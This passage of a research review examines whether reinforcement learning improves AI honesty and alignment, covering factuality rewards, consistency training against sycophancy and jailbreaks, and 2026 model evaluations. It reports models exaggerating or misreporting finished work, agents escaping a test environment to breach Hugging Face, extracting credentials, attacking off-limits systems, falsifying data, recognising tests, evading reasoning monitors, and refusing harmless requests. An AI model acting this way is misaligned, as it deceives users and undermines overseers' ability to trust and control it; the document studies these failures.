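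RL caused a different problem by making the answers less relevant. With a reward for precision alone, precision rose from 45.0% to 69.7% and the number of supported claims rose to 30.0, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then added a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The reward formula probably kept answers from shrinking because it divided by the number of claims plus one, which gives a single correct claim only 0.5 and ten correct claims 0.91.

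Adding a reward for detail made the answers even less relevant, and the judge preferred them only 36.9% of the time. The researchers succeeded when they gave a bonus to answers that a model grader preferred to the original model's. Precision reached 68.1%, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. So a search could check whether each claim had support, but the researchers needed a model grader to tell whether the claims answered the question.

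Precision rose by 19 to 33 points on each of the six test sets, so the improvement wasn't limited to one style of factual question. But no people checked the results, and a claim can be supported on the web and still be false. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar check to the reasoning before the answer. A language model checks whether the evidence supports each sentence, and the average score is added to the reward for a right answer. This makes it harder for a model to earn full reward if it uses invented facts to reach a right answer.

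### The same answer under pressure

Some dishonesty shows up only when a researcher compares two replies. A model may give the right answer to a plain question, then agree with a wrong answer after the user says they prefer it. Researchers can detect this sycophancy without knowing the right answer, because the user's preference shouldn't change the answer to a question of fact.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues used this idea at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They asked a model a plain question and saved its reply. Then they added a misleading remark to the question and trained the model to give the saved reply. They did the same with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, for example by asking it to play a character who never says no. A second method trained the model to keep its internal activity, rather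 than its words, the same with and without the added text.

For sycophancy, the researchers trained on three sets of questions and tested on a fourth, MMLU. Both methods made the models more resistant to wrong suggestions, and matching the replies did so without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. On one jailbreak test, matching the replies cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

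Consistency training can't make a model perform better under pressure than it already does without it. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, but switches to a wrong answer on half of those when a user suggests one, leaving it right only 35% of the time. Perfect consistency would restore the 70%, but the model would also keep its wrong answers under pressure. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe. To prevent this, they used only requests that the model had already handled safely, which requires judging what is safe.

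Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extend the method to other kinds of pressure in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They studied prompts that lead a model to take on a historical figure's identity by listing harmless facts about that person. They used 200 examples to train a model to ignore such facts about Hitler. When the training worked by matching the model's replies, the model also stopped adopting the identities of 43 other figures it hadn't been trained on.

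A model trained with inoculation prompting may misbehave again if a later prompt repeats the permission it had in training. Gautam and colleagues trained models to respond to such prompts as they would without the permission, and misconduct fell to nearly zero in three models.

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what a consistency reward would do in large-scale RL. A program could easily calculate such a reward for multiple-choice questions, but training would also have to reward correct answers. Otherwise a model could get the full reward by always choosing the first option.

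### What an answer key leaves out

A well-calibrated model can still deceive people. Suppose a buyer asks about a used car, and the model replies that it is 95% sure the car passed its inspection in March but leaves out that the brakes failed in June. The model has misled the buyer, even though its claim is true and its confidence is accurate. A precision reward wouldn't catch the omission either, since it scores only the claims a model makes. A model could also hide a dangerous ability during a test by giving wrong answers with zero confidence, and its calibration would look perfect.

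A program can partly check fairness by comparing replies. For example, it can change the name on a loan application and see whether the model's decision changes. But someone first has to decide which details shouldn't matter. Most people would say that a name shouldn't and an income should, but they disagree about age or postcode. Which details matter also depends on the request, since a user's opinion is irrelevant to a question of fact but relevant when the user wants help choosing a present.

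Checks for restraint have a similar limit. A program can detect that an agent opened a forbidden file, but not that it used a permitted tool more aggressively than its user would have wanted. Checkable rewards work best where people already agree on what counts as a mistake, and many of the hardest questions about values arise where they don't yet agree.

A critic could also object that calibration is a skill, so its broad transfer reveals little about values. Damani and colleagues' results partly support this. On the six untrained tests, the calibration-trained model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better (0.68) than the probabilities the other copy assigned to the words of its answers (0.60), so training seems to have improved the model's ability to judge its own work. On HotpotQA, however, those probabilities scored 0.72, while the same copy's stated confidence scored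 0.50, no better than chance. The probabilities contained useful information about the copy's reliability that was missing from its stated confidence. Rewarding calibration therefore probably taught the model both to judge its answers better and to report that judgment, and the reporting is much closer to what people mean by honesty.

### Does checkable honesty spread?

Rewards for checkable honesty and consistency would matter far more if they also improved conduct that nobody can check. They might do so if training shapes a model's persona, because a character who admits uncertainty may also tend to admit mistakes and refuse to flatter. But a model could learn something narrower, such as reporting its confidence on questions with definite answers. It would lose no reward by continuing to flatter users elsewhere.

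The experiments on calibration, abstention and factuality mostly can't distinguish these possibilities, because they measured transfer to other questions with known answers or checkable claims. OpenAI found that rewarding good conduct in health conversations reduced cheating on code, but it used model graders and rewarded many traits at once.

Gautam and colleagues come closer to a test. They trained copies of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to be consistent under one kind of pressure and measured how the copies responded to other kinds. One kind was repeated rejection, which can make Gemma models produce text that resembles distress. Lower scores are better in every column.

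| Training | Sycophancy, relative to the original model | Share of jailbreaks that succeed | Frustration, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although the training included no sycophantic prompts. But training against frustration made jailbreaks much more successful. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which helps with an impatient user but is wrong when someone asks for a weapon. They conclude that consistency carries over when two situations call for the same correction and can backfire when they call for opposite ones.

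The results come from one model. The copy trained against jailbreaks became no better at resisting them on this test, so it isn't clear what it learned that made it less sycophantic. Gautam and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani, which found that consistency training can reinforce misalignment a model already has.

Researchers could run a more direct test with Damani and colleagues' two copies, which learned from the same questions with the same optimizer and differed mainly in whether the reward included calibration. They could give both copies tasks where a model might hide a mistake, flatter a user or claim work it hadn't done. If the calibration-trained copy behaved better, that would be evidence that a reward a program can calculate also improves conduct the program can't score. The tests would also have to include refusals and harmful requests, because the frustration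 result shows that a model can improve on the behaviour developers reward and become more dangerous elsewhere.

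## How models trained this way behave in use

Developers have used more RL with each generation of reasoning models, so the released models are a rough test of whether alignment improves along with skill. If RL improved only skill, newer models should behave no better than older ones, and perhaps worse. In developers' own tests, they mostly behave better. But some people who give them long, difficult work say the models persistently make poor results look good, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

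### Leike's evidence that alignment has kept pace

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, makes the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He had worried that a lot of RL would produce models that pursue their own goals and deceive people, and the first models trained this way supported that worry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, o1 showed high rates of deception, and o3 lied a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived testers at record rates, though Anthropic corrected most of this before release. In 2025, Leike was nervous enough about the trend to write an internal memo.

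Leike's evidence that the trend reversed comes mainly from automated auditing. An auditor model is given a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. The auditor tries to provoke the tested model into misbehaving, and a third model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. He calls the method very imperfect but the best available, and says that other tests and users' impressions agree with its results.

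He credits simple interventions. To stop models from blackmailing people and doing similar harm as agents, Anthropic added some supervised examples, RL prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling. The rate of such behaviour has stayed near zero since Sonnet 4.5, although Kutasov and colleagues found Sonnet 4.5 less reliable in situations far from its training.

Leike's account is good evidence against the fear that more RL inevitably makes models less aligned. It is weaker evidence that values generalize as far as reasoning, because the repair combined several methods and targeted misconduct Anthropic already knew about. Leike also thinks it would be fairly easy to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude. If so, developers can currently steer a model's conduct easily, but training doesn't lead to good conduct unless they steer it that way, which is close to what Soares argued.

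### Overselling on tasks that are hard to check

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, gives a much less favourable account of some of the same models. It draws mostly on its author's personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which would let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model didn't add the interruptions or test anything, and the existing tests passed only because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described the leftover code as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier versions. When the author asked directly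 whether it had done the conversion, the model said it hadn't.

That ready admission suggests the model could recognise the gap but didn't mention it unprompted. Damani and colleagues found something similar on a small scale, where a model's word probabilities contained information about its reliability that its stated confidence left out.

These problems were most common on large tasks, on tasks unlike ordinary software engineering, and on tasks that a program can't easily check. On some very hard tasks without a clean automatic score, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. The author mainly attributes this to poor grading during RL. If a grader can't tell whether difficult work is complete, a model may get a higher reward by skipping the part most likely to fail visibly and not mentioning it. Critics of model graders predict this behavior. The author adds that character training and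 inoculation prompting haven't overcome the problem in practice, though people might have hoped they would.

This is one person's experience, and the author acknowledges that it comes from unusual work, in which agents run unsupervised on problems near the limit of their ability. Hard tasks also expose incompetence, which can be difficult to distinguish from misconduct. Opus 4.5, for example, often stopped just before reaching the limit on how much text it could handle. Opus 4.6 has a limit five times as large and left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Being close to the limit would explain why a model stops early, but not why it then reports that it has finished.

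The author also asked other copies of the model to review the work. They assessed simple cases reasonably well but often missed cheating unless the author told them what kind to look for. Even then, a persuasive write-up sometimes fooled them. A model grader has to judge the same write-ups during training, so using graders as capable as the model may not be enough.

Leike and the Redwood author could both be right, because they looked for different things. Auditors try to provoke misconduct that a judge can recognise from a transcript, such as blackmail. But to catch an exaggerated report on hours of research, a judge would have to check the research. The Redwood author also suspects that Anthropic has fitted its models too closely to its own measures.

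The post gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but predicted that similar ones would very likely persist where even human experts often disagree about the quality of the work. These predictions could help test the explanation, since poor grading would be less convincing as a cause if overselling disappeared equally from both kinds of task.

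### Anthropic's later models

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with most major models, show progress, but not with every release. In its tests, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview, but more aligned than most older Claude models. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, even though its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions.

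Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had the best score to date on Anthropic's automated audit, which now covers roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it is also much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it has been given or to take actions that are hard to reverse. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in the agentic tests in Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026). A high average score can hide such weaknesses, particularly since scores on different alignment tests correlated only weakly across OpenAI's models.

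Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk over the same summer. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from its most capable public model as very low. Its August risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and Anthropic kept that rating for Opus 5.5 in September. A more capable model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous, because it can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

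### The Hugging Face incident and GPT-6 Astra

The most serious of OpenAI's incidents became public in July 2026. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI models working on extremely difficult cybersecurity problems escaped from an isolated test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that the models seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

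Problems of this kind usually have a checkable solution, because an agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The incident therefore counts against the objection that only vague tasks with weak graders produce misconduct. It looks more like the impossible coding tasks on which models learn to cheat, where honest work gets no reward but a shortcut might. We can't tell from the incident alone whether earlier training had rewarded such shortcuts.

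OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table shows how often each model misbehaved without the extra safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

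| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during a very hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |

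OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model couldn't have trained on them. The third test bears most directly on generalization. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident and planted an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks, but had not built training environments with traps like this one. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, but it never attacked the planted target, even when it failed.

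This is some of the best evidence from a released model that training on conduct generalizes to unfamiliar tasks. But OpenAI didn't compare Astra with a copy trained without those penalties, so another change between the two models may have caused the improvement.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given its coding agent, Codex, and had each model continue from the same point while another model simulated the tools. A monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, which covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, and Astra received 34. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a thousand.

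The remaining cases were not trivial. In one, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Searching for credentials was one kind of misconduct that became more common.

The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to misconduct that was harder to detect. OpenAI expects monitors to catch most highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning, but subtle sabotage can look like an honest mistake.

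### Tests by outsiders and the shelved release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated security problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that in 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its task and attacked outside software projects, all of them simulated. When the instructions ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra could evidently follow the rule when told it, but did not reliably infer it, even though it had not attacked the off-limits target in OpenAI's own test.

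In further results that AISI published on 28 September, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web. That reverses the order in OpenAI's tests. Part of the difference may be ability, since a more capable model will complete attacks that a weaker one attempts but can't finish. Astra also often considered whether the environment was fake, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

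Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a large improvement on a different task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research project, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

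The improvement didn't carry over dependably to OpenAI's next model. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had singled out staying within scope as a strength of GPT-6 Astra. The decision suggests that alignment has to be achieved again at each new level of capability, although it also shows that testing can catch a failure before release.

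### Why released models can't settle the question

Developers don't publish the share of RL they devote to values, so outsiders can't relate a model's behavior to the amount of value training it received. OpenAI says the changes behind Astra's better alignment ranged from what was in its pre-training data to how it was graded during RL. Good results could mean that a little value training generalized widely, that OpenAI used a lot of it, or that OpenAI fixed the tasks that had rewarded cheating. These explanations would have different implications for the proposal to train values like reasoning.

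The tests also change between models. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. OpenAI went from tracking 6 kinds of misconduct to 11, and had already updated some of Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of its release. These changes probably improve the tests, but they make generations of models harder to compare.

Keeping the tests fixed would create a different problem. Redwood Research points out that misconduct is most common near the limit of what a model can do. Suppose two models both cheat on 40% of the tasks they can't solve honestly, and on no others. The older model can't solve 50% of the tasks in a test, so it cheats on 20% of the test. For the newer one, that share is only 10%, so it cheats on 4%. It cheats a fifth as often, although its disposition is the same. If users then give it harder work, half of which it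 can't do, its cheating rate rises to 20%.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test recognition that shows in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

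Leike thinks the effect of test awareness is small for Anthropic's models. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more alert to tests, the model became less aware of them and also less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding bad conduct, misalignment should have risen. But awareness has increased again since. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that one measure of that model's awareness rose while another fell, and Anthropic chose to trust the one that rose.

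All of this evidence comes from models whose work people can still mostly follow. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, agree with Hubinger that the hardest challenge will come with models smarter than their overseers. Leike expects many current methods will then no longer work as they do now, because developers would be trying to raise a model's score on a test they could neither read nor fully trust.
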